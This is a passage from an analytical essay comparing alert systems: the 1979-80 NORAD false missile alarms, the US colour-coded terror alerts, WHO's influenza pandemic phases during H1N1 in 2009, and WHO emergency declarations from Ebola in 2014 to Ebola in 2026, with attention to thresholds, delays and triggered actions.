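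During one of these alarms, Brzezinski reportedly woke at three in the morning to a call about 2,200 incoming missiles and was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other sensors had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. June fits better because the November alarm came in daylight.

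### June 1980: a faulty chip

At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. NORAD's own screens showed none. Strategic Air Command still ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. It took this precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape. About twelve minutes into the incident, the Pentagon's screens began showing missiles too.

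The officers soon concluded that the data were false, because the sensors had detected no launch, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under Pacific Command's procedures, such a conference was a reason to launch its airborne command post, which took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. When an action is tied to an alert level, declaring that level triggers the action, whatever the official intended.

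The fault was in a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages formatted like real attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's officers could not see the error because their own screens received the data by another route. On 6 June they reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

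The sensors were independent, but the command posts still relied on a shared link that could corrupt their data. The satellites and a newer type of radar also sent their data directly to all four posts. NORAD later changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of what it was sending out. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feed before alerting crews.

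Accounts differ on how close this came to disaster. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, since people had caught the error and no bomber had left on a mission. In 1985 a GAO witness told Congress that the false warnings had brought forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Brown wrote in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the failures had weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that repeated false alarms might cause officers to ignore a real one. Researchers have since studied this effect among the public.

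The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same errors could have ended worse during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, according to the National Security Archive. This seems right. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that relatively low tension in November 1979 made officers sceptical from the start. In a crisis, they would have had reason to find the warning plausible. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether controllers could have handled a real attack that began amid stray data.

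The two senators wanted to separate judging whether an attack was under way from responding to it. A commander whose bombers may be destroyed on the runway has good reason to act on weak evidence, as Strategic Air Command did twice that week, so someone without that worry should assess the evidence.

The Soviet Union could also see these precautions. After the November alarm Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". But in 1980 a US defense official, questioned by journalists, would not rule out a chain reaction in which Soviet officers saw an American alert and raised their own. Starting engines protects bombers from a surprise attack, but a country would also do it before launching one. Rival AI developers could similarly misread each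 other's precautions.

### The colour-coded terror alert

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush created the Homeland Security Advisory System. It had five levels: green for a low risk of terrorist attack, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe. The attorney general set the level at first, and the secretary of homeland security took over in 2003. Bush directed them to consider whether a threat was credible, corroborated, specific or imminent, and how grave it might be. He set no thresholds and did not make corroboration a condition for raising the level.

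Federal agencies had to plan protective measures for each colour, while states, cities and companies could choose their own. The public received little advice beyond staying alert and carrying on as normal. A resident of Ohio who heard that the alert level had risen from yellow to orange did not know what sort of attack officials feared, or where, and had no obvious precaution to take comparable to fitting flood boards before a flood.

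The level started at yellow and never fell below it. The government raised the whole country to orange five times in 2002 and 2003. It later raised the level for particular sectors, such as financial firms in New York and Washington in 2004 and public transport in 2005. In August 2006, after British police broke up a plot to bomb airliners, it used red for flights from Britain to the United States, the only time it used that level. Aviation then stayed at orange until the system ended almost five years later. Officials risked blame if they lowered the level, and nothing in the system required them to reconsider it.

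### The charge of politics

The alert for financial firms came on 1 August 2004, three days after the Democratic Party's convention. Officials soon acknowledged that much of the intelligence behind it was several years old, and some Democrats suggested that Bush was using the alert to help his re-election. Tom Ridge, the secretary of homeland security, replied, "We don't do politics in the Department of Homeland Security." In 2006 Dhiren Barot, a British member of al-Qaeda who had studied buildings named in the alert, pleaded guilty in a London court to conspiracy to murder. His plea showed that the plot was real, but not that an attack was near in August 2004.

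Ridge himself revived the charge in his 2009 memoir, *The Test of Our Times*. He wrote that just before the 2004 election, the attorney general, John Ashcroft, and the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, argued for raising the level after a new video from Osama bin Laden. Ridge wondered whether the motive was security or politics. He opposed the change, and the level stayed the same. Others involved denied that politics had played any part, and Ridge later said he had not meant to accuse his colleagues of it.

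This is weak evidence of manipulation, but officials had no good way to answer the charge because the evidence behind the alerts was secret and the system had no threshold. People had to decide whether they trusted the officials. An inspector at a nuclear plant, by contrast, can compare a declaration with the instrument record and a written threshold.

### The review and the replacement

In July 2009 a new secretary, Janet Napolitano, asked a task force to review the system. Its leaders were Frances Townsend, Bush's former homeland security adviser, and William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA. The task force reported that September that the system worked fairly well for government agencies and industry but communicated poorly with the public, who had lost confidence in it. Members disagreed about whether to keep the colours, but agreed that alerts should be more specific and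 that officials should be more willing to lower the level.

Napolitano replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which began in April 2011 and has no permanent level. The department issues an "elevated" alert for a credible threat and an "imminent" alert for a credible, specific and impending one. Each alert describes the threat as far as secrecy allows, recommends steps people can take, and has an expiry date. It ends on that date unless officials extend it, whereas a colour level stayed in force until officials changed it.

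The new threshold was too high for much of what officials wanted to say. The department issued no alert of either kind in the first four years, and in December 2015 it added a third product, the bulletin, for general trends that did not meet the standard for an alert. Bulletins also expire, but the department has often replaced them with new ones, so the public has again been under a general warning for long stretches, although bulletins explain the concern in words.

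## The six pandemic phases and the 2009 influenza declaration

Unlike the American colour code, the pandemic scale of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, had fairly precise published thresholds. In June 2009 WHO declared the top level for H1N1, a new influenza virus commonly called swine flu. The declaration met the published criterion, but critics still accused WHO of raising a false alarm, and some said it had done so to enrich vaccine manufacturers.

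Much of the dispute arose because WHO's phases measured how far a virus had spread, but many people thought they measured how dangerous it was.

### What the phases measured

WHO first drew up its phases in 1999, two years after the first human cases of H5N1 bird flu in Hong Kong. It revised them in 2005 and again in April 2009. The criteria below come from the last version, in WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness and response* (2009).

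| Phase | Criterion | Estimated probability of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | An animal virus has caused at most sporadic cases or small clusters in people | Uncertain |
| 4 | An animal or mixed human-animal virus is spreading between people well enough to sustain community-level outbreaks, and this has been verified | Medium to high |
| 5 | Two or more countries of a single WHO region have sustained community-level outbreaks of that virus | High to certain |
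| 6 | As phase 5, plus sustained community-level outbreaks in at least one other country in another WHO region | Pandemic in progress |

WHO divides the world into six regions, one of which covers all of the Americas. The alert could therefore stay at phase 5 even if the virus caused outbreaks in every country from Canada to Argentina. Sustained community spread in one European country would then be enough to raise it to phase 6. A traveller who brings the virus home does not count towards either phase, because the virus has to keep spreading in the community.

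The criteria do not include deaths or hospital admissions, so a virus that caused nothing worse than a cold could reach phase 6. H5N1 killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, but the alert for it had never risen above phase 3 because the virus seldom passed between people.

WHO had good reasons to base the phases on spread. Laboratories can confirm within days that a virus has reached a new country, while its severity may stay unclear for months because doctors see the sickest patients first and nobody knows how many others recovered at home. Spread is also a leading indicator, since deaths follow infections. But how many deaths follow depends on the virus, and the phases did not measure severity. WHO planned to assess it separately, as mild, intermediate or severe.

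The guidance called the phases a planning tool that corresponded only loosely to risk. But it also printed a probability and a list of actions beside them, so it was understandable for readers to treat them as more than a planning tool.

### From phase 3 to phase 6

In March and April 2009 Mexico had outbreaks of severe respiratory illness, and two children in southern California caught a new flu virus. On 23 April laboratories in Canada and the United States found that the Mexican and Californian viruses were identical. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the report of a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, gives the fullest account of what WHO did next. The figures for 11 June come from UN News (2009).

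| Date | Known spread | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | Nearly 1,000 cases in Mexico, most of them unconfirmed, and a handful in the United States | International emergency declared, phase 3 kept |
| 27 April | Confirmed cases in Canada, Spain and the UK as well | Phase 4 |
| 29 April | 148 confirmed cases in nine countries | Phase 5 |
| 11 June | 28,774 confirmed cases in 74 countries, with 144 deaths | Phase 6 |
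| 10 August 2010 | Confirmed cases in more than 214 countries and territories | Pandemic declared over |

The emergency declared on 25 April was the first public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm that WHO's director-general can raise under the International Health Regulations after consulting an emergency committee of outside experts. The committee also advised the director-general, Margaret Chan, to leave the pandemic phase unchanged until more was known about the virus, so WHO briefly had a declared emergency without a higher phase.

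The planned response to phase 4 was called rapid containment. Health workers would try to stop the virus at its source with quarantine and large quantities of antiviral drugs, and modellers thought they would have three weeks at most. By the time Chan declared phase 4, the virus was already in too many places, and she said in the same statement that containment was not feasible. The planners had been thinking of H5N1, which spread so poorly between people that an early outbreak might have been stoppable.

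Two days later Chan consulted the emergency committee's chair, vice-chair and rapporteur, who agreed that the virus had already technically met the criterion for phase 5. She announced phase 5 that evening.

WHO took another six weeks to declare phase 6, although dozens of countries outside the Americas had cases by then, because it was waiting for sustained community spread in a second region. According to *WHO declares pandemic of novel H1N1 virus* (2009), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, signs of such spread were growing in Australia, Chile and the UK. Chile is in the same WHO region as Mexico, so the decisive evidence must have come from Australia or the UK.

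The criterion left officials more discretion than its wording suggests, because they had to judge when a series of local outbreaks had become "sustained". The emergency committee also met about a week before the declaration to consider the disease's severity, which was not part of the criterion. On 11 June its members unanimously advised Chan to declare phase 6.

WHO tried hard to explain that a higher phase did not mean a worse disease. Keiji Fukuda, its senior flu official, told reporters this two days before the declaration. Chan said on the day that she expected a pandemic "of moderate severity", a term missing from WHO's three-point scale, and that most patients recovered quickly without treatment. Ban Ki-moon, the UN secretary-general, said that the new alert level, the highest on the scale, was "not in itself a cause for alarm", according to UN News' *Ban stresses preparedness as UN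 declares global flu pandemic* (2009).

### What phase 6 set off

On paper, moving from phase 5 to phase 6 changed little, because the guidance listed the same national actions for both. Countries with outbreaks were to carry out their pandemic plans, and the rest were to prepare to do so at once.

The effect of a change in phase depended on what each government had written into its own plan. WHO reviewed 119 national plans and found that 68% followed the 2005 version of its phases, while only about half the countries had set their own triggers. Some governments acted when the global phase rose, although they had no cases, and others acted before it rose. The UK, for example, had activated its plan by 27 April, when it confirmed its first cases. A single global level could hardly have suited both the countries that the virus reached early, which tended to find WHO's declarations late, and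 those it reached later, which tended to find them premature.

The most expensive consequence was that WHO's declaration of phase 6 triggered advance agreements some governments had signed with vaccine manufacturers. These agreements were sensible because manufacturers grow most flu vaccine in chicken eggs, the first doses took about five months to arrive, and world capacity fell far short of demand. A government that waited to see how bad the pandemic was would have been among the last to get vaccine.

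Under WHO's guidance, its process for deciding whether manufacturers should switch from seasonal to pandemic vaccine was to start independently of any phase change, because production took so long. Buyers and sellers, however, tied their contracts to phase 6. The declaration therefore set off an action that WHO did not control, as with the airborne command post in June 1980.

By the time vaccine was plentiful, public interest had waned in some countries. Tests had also shown that one dose was usually enough, though governments had planned for two. Some governments had large surpluses, while many poorer countries had little or no vaccine. WHO eventually delivered 78 million donated doses to 77 countries. *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, a June 2010 editorial in the medical journal BMJ, cites an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that manufacturers made $7 billion to $10 billion in profit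 from the vaccines.

Other harms were unrelated to phase 6. Several countries banned pork from North America early in the outbreak, and one ordered all its pigs culled, although people were not catching the virus from pork. Airlines cancelled flights to Mexico. WHO advised throughout against restricting travel or trade.

### The accusations

A year after the declaration, two criticisms of WHO appeared within days of each other. One was a report by the British MP Paul Flynn, which accused WHO of a lack of transparency and said that the response had wasted public money and caused unjustified fear. The social, health and family affairs committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments, approved the report. CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* reports that the full assembly was to debate it on 24 June 2010.

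The other attack was an investigation by the BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found that some of the experts who had advised WHO on pandemics had financial ties to drug companies, and that WHO had not published those ties. One expert had written WHO's 2004 advice on stockpiling antiviral drugs while taking consultancy and lecture fees from Roche, which makes the antiviral oseltamivir (Tamiflu). The BMJ's editorial went further and said that WHO's key decisions had been far from free of commercial influence, but the investigation had not shown that the ties changed any decision.

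Chan replied in a letter, "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making" (Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). WHO also said it had proper procedures for handling conflicts of interest.

The Fineberg committee investigated the charge and found no evidence that companies had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions. It interviewed staff, advisers and industry representatives and had free access to WHO's internal documents. It also noted that WHO had delayed declaring phase 6 until community spread in several regions was undeniable, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to trigger contracts. I think this is the strongest point in WHO's favour because anyone can check the dates.

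The review committee had some ties to the people it was judging. WHO appointed it, and its original members included John Mackenzie, who had chaired the emergency committee and who resigned from the review partway through. The review committee still criticized WHO's handling of conflicts of interest. Five members of the emergency committee and one of its advisers had declared potential conflicts. WHO judged none of them serious enough to exclude anyone, and published them only after the pandemic was over.

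Until then, WHO had also kept secret the names of all the emergency committee's members except the chair, saying this protected them from outside pressure. The Fineberg committee accepted the motive but thought the secrecy had fed suspicion that WHO had something to hide. WHO usually names its expert advisers at the end of a meeting, which may last a day, but this committee served for more than 15 months. The reviewers recommended that WHO name future members and disclose their relevant interests on appointment, and let the public comment. They also criticised Chan's decision to consult only part of the committee before phase 5.

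Critics also claimed that WHO had changed the definition of a pandemic so that a mild virus would qualify. One of WHO's web pages had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and in early May 2009 WHO removed the phrase without notice or explanation. The Fineberg committee found that the official definition had depended only on spread and that the page had been inconsistent with it. In the committee's view, the unannounced change invited suspicion, and WHO made matters worse by being slow to admit the confusion.

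WHO had also published its revised phases on 25 April, the day of the first emergency declaration. The timing was a coincidence, though it looked suspicious. The revision had begun in November 2007, and WHO had opened a draft for public comment in October and November 2008, months before anyone knew of the virus. *Facts About the Definition of the Pandemic Influenza (H1N1) 2009*, published by PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, added to the confusion. It confirmed that severity was not part of the definition but said that WHO was working to include it.

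### Was it a false alarm?

Laboratories confirmed more than 18,449 deaths (Medical Xpress, 2013), only a small part of the total. Most people who die of flu are never tested, so researchers later used models to estimate the true number. CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, a report of an interview with the committee's chairman, gives a range of 105,700 to 395,600, roughly six to 21 times the confirmed count.

Even the top of that range is well below the one to four million deaths in each of the 1957 and 1968 pandemics, and is close to the toll of a fairly mild flu season. But the dead were much younger, so the pandemic took more years of life than such a season would. In the United States, 87% of those who died were under 65, and a child's risk of dying was about seven times that in a typical flu season.

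The declaration was correct about spread, since the virus reached nearly every country. But most people feared a great many deaths, and by that standard the declaration was largely a false alarm, even though WHO had said the same day that it did not expect a severe pandemic.

This does not mean that WHO or the governments were wrong to act. The Fineberg committee argued that critics should judge them by what they could have known at the time. Of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August 2009 a panel of scientists advising the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. Its midpoint turned out to be about five times too high. The scenario came too late to influence a decision made in June, but it shows that experts were still worried long after governments had to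 order vaccine.

As with the flood boards, a government that orders vaccine sensibly should expect to order doses it doesn't need fairly often. The design's weakness was that a single indicator triggered the whole commitment. A contract could have reserved factory capacity when the virus spread and fixed the number of doses later, as evidence about severity came in, though manufacturers would presumably have charged for this flexibility.

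Lowering the level was also awkward. A pandemic virus usually becomes one of the ordinary seasonal strains and remains widespread after the emergency has passed, so a measure of spread gives little help in deciding when to lower the level. The emergency committee had to use its judgement. WHO kept phase 6 in force for 14 months, which some countries thought too long.

### The phases since 2013

The Fineberg committee wanted to keep defining a pandemic by its spread and to measure severity separately, using agreed indicators such as hospital admissions and deaths. WHO and its member states could practise on seasonal flu every year, so the method would be familiar when a pandemic came. The committee also found that the scale had more levels than distinct responses, and suggested cutting it to three levels: baseline, alert and pandemic.

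WHO replaced the 2009 guidance in June 2013. *Pandemic (influenza)*, a glossary entry from the European research project ASSET, quotes the new text. The global phases still describe the spread of a new flu virus, now "taking account of the disease it causes", but WHO has "clearly uncoupled" them from country-level decisions. Each government is supposed to assess the risk to its own population and act on that assessment.

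As of late 2024, WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness* still used this approach. It has four global phases (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition), none of which is linked to national action. Countries are to plan for several scenarios and scale their response to the severity they find, which may differ from place to place.

This prevents a repeat of 2009 only if governments and manufacturers also keep the global phase out of their contracts. It is also difficult for poorer countries. The Fineberg committee cited a WHO questionnaire in which as few as 10% of the countries that replied said they had fully established the capacities the International Health Regulations require for detecting and responding to outbreaks. A health ministry that cannot measure severity itself has lost a crude trigger and may have nothing to replace it.

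## WHO emergency declarations from Ebola in 2014 to Ebola in 2026

The six pandemic phases applied only to influenza, whereas WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) over any disease. Until September 2025, PHEICs had no levels. The director-general could declare one or not, and had no milder warning with legal standing. Since the PHEIC rules took effect in 2007, WHO has convened expert committees on 12 events and declared nine of them PHEICs, according to Tribune Online's *Ebola* (2026).

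### How WHO declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, put the first duty on the government where an outbreak occurs. Its health officials must assess any urgent report within 48 hours by asking four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
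- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, one case is enough. The threshold is low because notifying WHO creates few obligations. A cluster of unexplained deaths in a border town would probably meet the threshold before any laboratory had found the cause.

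The 24-hour deadline runs from the assessment, so it does not hurry a government that has not noticed an outbreak or is unwilling to investigate. WHO may therefore also act on reports from doctors, charities or journalists. It must ask the government to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government turns down WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO may share what it knows with other countries. WHO cannot send inspectors into a country without the government's consent.

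To qualify as a PHEIC, an event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The regulations set no numerical thresholds for these criteria, so declaring a PHEIC relies more on judgment than assigning the flu phases did.

The director-general first consults the affected government, then convenes an emergency committee of experts from a standing roster. The affected country can present its case to the committee and usually has a nominee on it. The committee gives advice and the director-general decides. If the director-general and the government still disagree after 48 hours about whether the event is a PHEIC, the committee must consider that question. If they agree that it is one, the director-general asks for the committee's views, under the regulations, on what WHO should recommend.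 This difference drew little attention until 2026.

After a declaration, the director-general issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers who leave the affected area. These lapse after three months unless WHO renews them, and the regulations define them as "non-binding advice". A country may impose stricter measures than WHO recommends. If it refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than a day, it must tell WHO why within 48 hours, and WHO can ask it to reconsider. A declaration also lets WHO share information the affected government gave it in confidence. It has few other legal effects and works mainly by attracting attention and money.

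The emergency ends when the director-general, again after taking the committee's advice, finds that the event no longer meets the definition. A PHEIC for polio that began in May 2014 was still in force 11 years later.

### West Africa, 2014

On 23 March 2014 WHO announced that Guinea had notified it of an Ebola outbreak with 49 cases and 29 deaths. The virus reached Liberia within days and Sierra Leone by May. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating many of the patients, called the outbreak unprecedented at the end of March and out of control in June. In July an infected traveller flew to Lagos, Nigeria's largest city. Margaret Chan, still director-general, convened a committee on 6 August and declared a PHEIC on 8 August. By then the affected countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths.

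In those 138 days the case count grew 35-fold, or about five doublings. The outbreak eventually caused more than 28,600 reported cases and 11,300 deaths.

Some of the delay was an honest mistake. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had mostly stayed in rural areas and ended within months, and none had exceeded 425 cases. When new cases in Guinea fell in April and May, this outbreak seemed to be ending the same way. But politics also contributed. Internal emails published by the Associated Press in 2015 showed that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June but worried that it could anger the governments concerned, hurt their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. Outside experts also suspected that the accusations over H1N1 had made WHO more cautious.

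WHO commissioned a review from an independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB. In July 2015, the panel called the delay in declaring an emergency unjustifiable and said that WHO's leaders had not shown enough independence or courage in the early months. But it also found that, as some officials had feared, nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had restricted travel or taken other measures that WHO had not advised, which harmed the affected countries. The panel asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, which could bring in help earlier without a full emergency declaration.

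A second panel, convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, wanted to move the decision from the director-general to a standing committee protected from political pressure. WHO's members did not adopt this proposal.

Large-scale help was slow to arrive even after Chan's declaration. On 16 September, the United States announced that it would send troops to build treatment centres, and the UN Security Council met on the outbreak two days later. By then, reported cases had roughly tripled since the declaration.

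### Three refusals over the Congo

On 1 August 2018 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in North Kivu, an eastern province with several armed conflicts. WHO's committee met that October and again in April 2019, and both times advised against declaring a PHEIC.

The Emergency Committee met for a third time on 14 June 2019, after the virus had crossed into Uganda. There had been 2,108 cases and 1,411 deaths. Preben Aavitsland, the acting chair, explained the decision not to declare an emergency to reporters in WHO's *Emergency Committee press conference* (2019). The committee agreed that the outbreak was extraordinary and could spread internationally, but thought that formal recommendations would not improve the response, because the Congo and Uganda were already sharing information and countries were already following WHO's advice. Aavitsland saw nothing to gain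 from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose, since airlines might stop flying to the area and neighbours might close their borders.

This was a sensible comparison of benefits and harms, but it is not part of the criteria. The committee was supposed to judge whether the event might need a coordinated international response, and instead judged whether declaring an emergency would help. The public could no longer tell from the absence of a PHEIC how dangerous the outbreak was, because the decision also depended on how the committee expected other governments to behave. Aavitsland was also wrong to tell reporters that states have to follow temporary recommendations.

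Reporters asked whether a PHEIC would help raise money, since WHO had received less than half of the $98 million it needed for February to July. Aavitsland replied that declaring one for this purpose would misuse the instrument. When asked how the members had voted, he said that such committees do not vote but agree on a statement, so nobody outside could tell how close the decision had been.

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had succeeded Chan, declared a PHEIC on 17 July, after the committee's fourth meeting. By then about 2,500 cases had been reported. PAHO's *Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2019) records that the committee cited the first case in Goma, a city of almost two million people on the Rwandan border. The change is hard to explain by the criteria alone, because the Goma patient was still inside the Congo, whereas the June cases had already spread to another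 country. The committee was still worried about trade, and warned states against using the declaration as an excuse for restrictions.

Within a week the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response, though it had already been preparing support. On 1 August Rwanda closed its border with Goma for several hours. These events suggest that both sides of the argument had some basis, but neither effect was large enough to settle it. The outbreak ended in June 2020 after 3,470 cases.

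The lack of a declaration had not held back WHO's own staff. WHO also grades emergencies internally, and according to PAHO it had kept the outbreak at level 3, the highest, for almost a year. WHO could raise the grade on this internal readiness scale without sending a signal to airlines or border officials.

### A week in January 2020

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019. Tedros convened an emergency committee on 22 January. Its members were divided, and they remained so when he reconvened them the next day. WHO had counted 581 cases of the new coronavirus, only ten of them outside China. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency under a system that allowed only a yes or no decision, and the committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros did not declare an emergency. The committee met again on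 30 January and supported a declaration, which he made the same day. By then WHO had counted 7,818 cases, including 82 in 18 countries outside China.

Reported cases had doubled nearly four times in that week, a 13-fold increase, compared with five doublings during the 138-day wait in 2014. Part of the increase came from Chinese laboratories catching up on tests, so the virus itself had not spread that fast. Even so, a count of days can be a poor measure of delay, because a week's delay over a fast-growing danger may do nearly as much harm as several months' delay over a slow-growing one.

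The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, chaired by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, examined this period at the request of WHO's members. In May 2021 it concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020. It also found that most governments did little after the declaration on 30 January, and called February a lost month. Many countries imposed strict measures only in March, around the time that Tedros first described the outbreak as a pandemic. Unlike the PHEIC, that word had no legal force under the regulations. It may have influenced governments more, but hospitals in northern Italy were also overflowing by then, and nobody can separate the two influences.

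People still disagree about whether an earlier declaration would have changed much. Governments' inaction in February suggests that it would not. Some of those that moved fastest, such as Taiwan and Singapore, had begun screening travellers weeks before the PHEIC, so they did not need one. But a warning on 22 January would have given health ministries another week to argue for tests and protective equipment, and a few might have used it. The evidence favours the view that an earlier declaration would have changed little, but it does not show that governments would ignore every alarm. The PHEIC they ignored declared an emergency but obliged them to do almost nothing. The panel wanted clear published criteria for a PHEIC, a more precautionary approach to applying them, and declarations that specified what countries should do.

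### Inconsistent committees and a divided one

For *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (BMJ Global Health, 2020), Lucia Mullen and colleagues read 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks and recorded which of the three criteria each statement relied on. The committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and inconsistently, and many statements did not explain which criteria the outbreak had met.

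The committees' advice could differ widely. In February 2016 one committee treated uncertainty as a reason to act, supporting a PHEIC over clusters of babies born with small heads in Brazil when scientists suspected the Zika virus but had not proved the link. The committee on MERS, a coronavirus that kills about a third of patients with confirmed infections, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 and never advised a declaration, mainly because it saw no sustained spread between people in the community.

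In 2022 mpox, a viral disease previously found mostly in Africa, began spreading in Europe and the Americas. A committee advised against a PHEIC in June, when there were about 3,000 cases. It met again on 21 July but could not reach a consensus. Tedros said nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. On 23 July he declared a PHEIC, with more than 16,000 reported cases in 75 countries and territories and five deaths. It was the first time a director-general had done so without the committee's support.

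Supporters pointed to the speed of the spread and to how little anyone understood about the new pattern of transmission. Opponents noted that few patients had died and that the disease was mostly confined to men who have sex with men, whom a global alarm might stigmatise. WHO published both sets of reasons, so people outside the meeting could judge them, which they had not been able to do in 2019.

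New cases peaked within weeks and then fell. When Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023, countries had reported about 87,000 cases and 140 deaths. The low toll may mean that the opponents were right about the danger, or it may reflect vaccination and changes in behaviour among the men most at risk. The declaration may have encouraged some of this.

### A level above the alarm

WHO's members agreed on changes to the regulations in June 2024. These added a second level, the pandemic emergency, with effect from 19 September 2025. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC that comes from a communicable disease and also meets four conditions:

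- It has "wide geographical spread" to and within several countries, or a high risk of it.
- It exceeds the capacity of health systems in those countries, or has a high risk of doing so.
- It causes "substantial social and/or economic disruption", or has a high risk of doing so.
- It requires "rapid, equitable and enhanced coordinated international action" across all of government and society.

All four must hold, so a virus that spread everywhere but caused only mild illness would be unlikely to qualify, although it would have under the 2009 flu scale. The references to high risk let the director-general declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fill, rather than wait for lagging indicators. But the regulations set no threshold for "high risk", and the new level leaves as much to judgment as the old one.

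The Stocking panel and the committee of January 2020 had asked instead for a level below the PHEIC that officials could declare while they were still unsure. During the negotiations, states rejected a proposal for one, an "early action alert" for events that needed WHO's recommendations but fell short of a PHEIC. The reform therefore left officials with the same first decision and the same reasons to delay it. It may still have made that decision a little easier, because a PHEIC is no longer the highest alarm and the director-general can declare one while saying that the danger is not a pandemic emergency.

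The higher level, a pandemic emergency, adds few duties. WHO must help countries obtain vaccines and other medical products in either kind of emergency. A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, would add more duties in a pandemic emergency. For example, participating manufacturers would make a share of their vaccine production available to WHO. WHO's members adopted the text in May 2025, but it could not open for signature until they had settled an annex. WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) reported in February that they were still negotiating the annex.

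Eleven states, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, have also rejected the 2024 changes. Seven said they needed their parliaments' approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. Until then, it is unclear what legal effect a pandemic emergency would have for those countries.

### May 2026: a declaration before the committee met

The first outbreak to test the new rules was also Ebola. On 15 May 2026 Uganda confirmed a case in a traveller from the Congo, and a second followed the next day, with no apparent link between them. In Ituri, a Congolese province on the Ugandan border, laboratories had confirmed eight cases, and officials suspected 246 more cases and 80 deaths. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus that had no approved vaccine or treatment.

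Tedros declared a PHEIC on 17 May. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) addresses each of the three criteria, which many earlier committee statements had not done. Much of the case for calling the event extraordinary rested on what officials did not know. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, at least four health workers had died, and clusters of deaths were appearing across Ituri. These signs pointed to a much larger outbreak than officials had counted. The event met the second criterion because two patients in Kampala showed that the virus had already crossed a border. It met the third because countries would have to coordinate to find out how far the virus had spread. Tedros also found that the event was not a pandemic emergency.

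The statement first counted a case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital. WHO corrected the text the same day after a second test was negative, and the declaration did not depend on that case.

Tedros declared the 2026 Ebola outbreak a PHEIC before convening a committee, which he told reporters on 20 May no director-general had done before (WHO, 2026). He had consulted the health ministers of both countries and thought the matter too urgent to wait. The regulations list the committee's advice among the things a director-general must consider. But when the affected governments agree that there is an emergency, the director-general has to ask the committee only about recommendations, and Tedros relied on this procedure. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, so it remains untested what would happen if a committee objected.

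Tedros could use the quick route only because both governments agreed that there was an emergency. If either had disputed this, he would have had to wait up to 48 hours and then take the question to the committee. A government that fears for its trade can therefore slow the process, though it cannot veto the declaration.

The table compares how long the main declarations took. The starting points differ because outbreaks come to light in different ways.

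| Outbreak | Starting point | Declaration | Days | Reported cases by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | WHO announces Guinea's notification, 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 1,711 |
| Ebola, Congo | Congo declares the outbreak, 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | About 2,500 |
| Covid-19 | WHO learns of the cluster, 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | 7,818 |
| Mpox | The UK informs WHO of a case, 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | More than 16,000 |
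| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | Uganda confirms a case, 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected |

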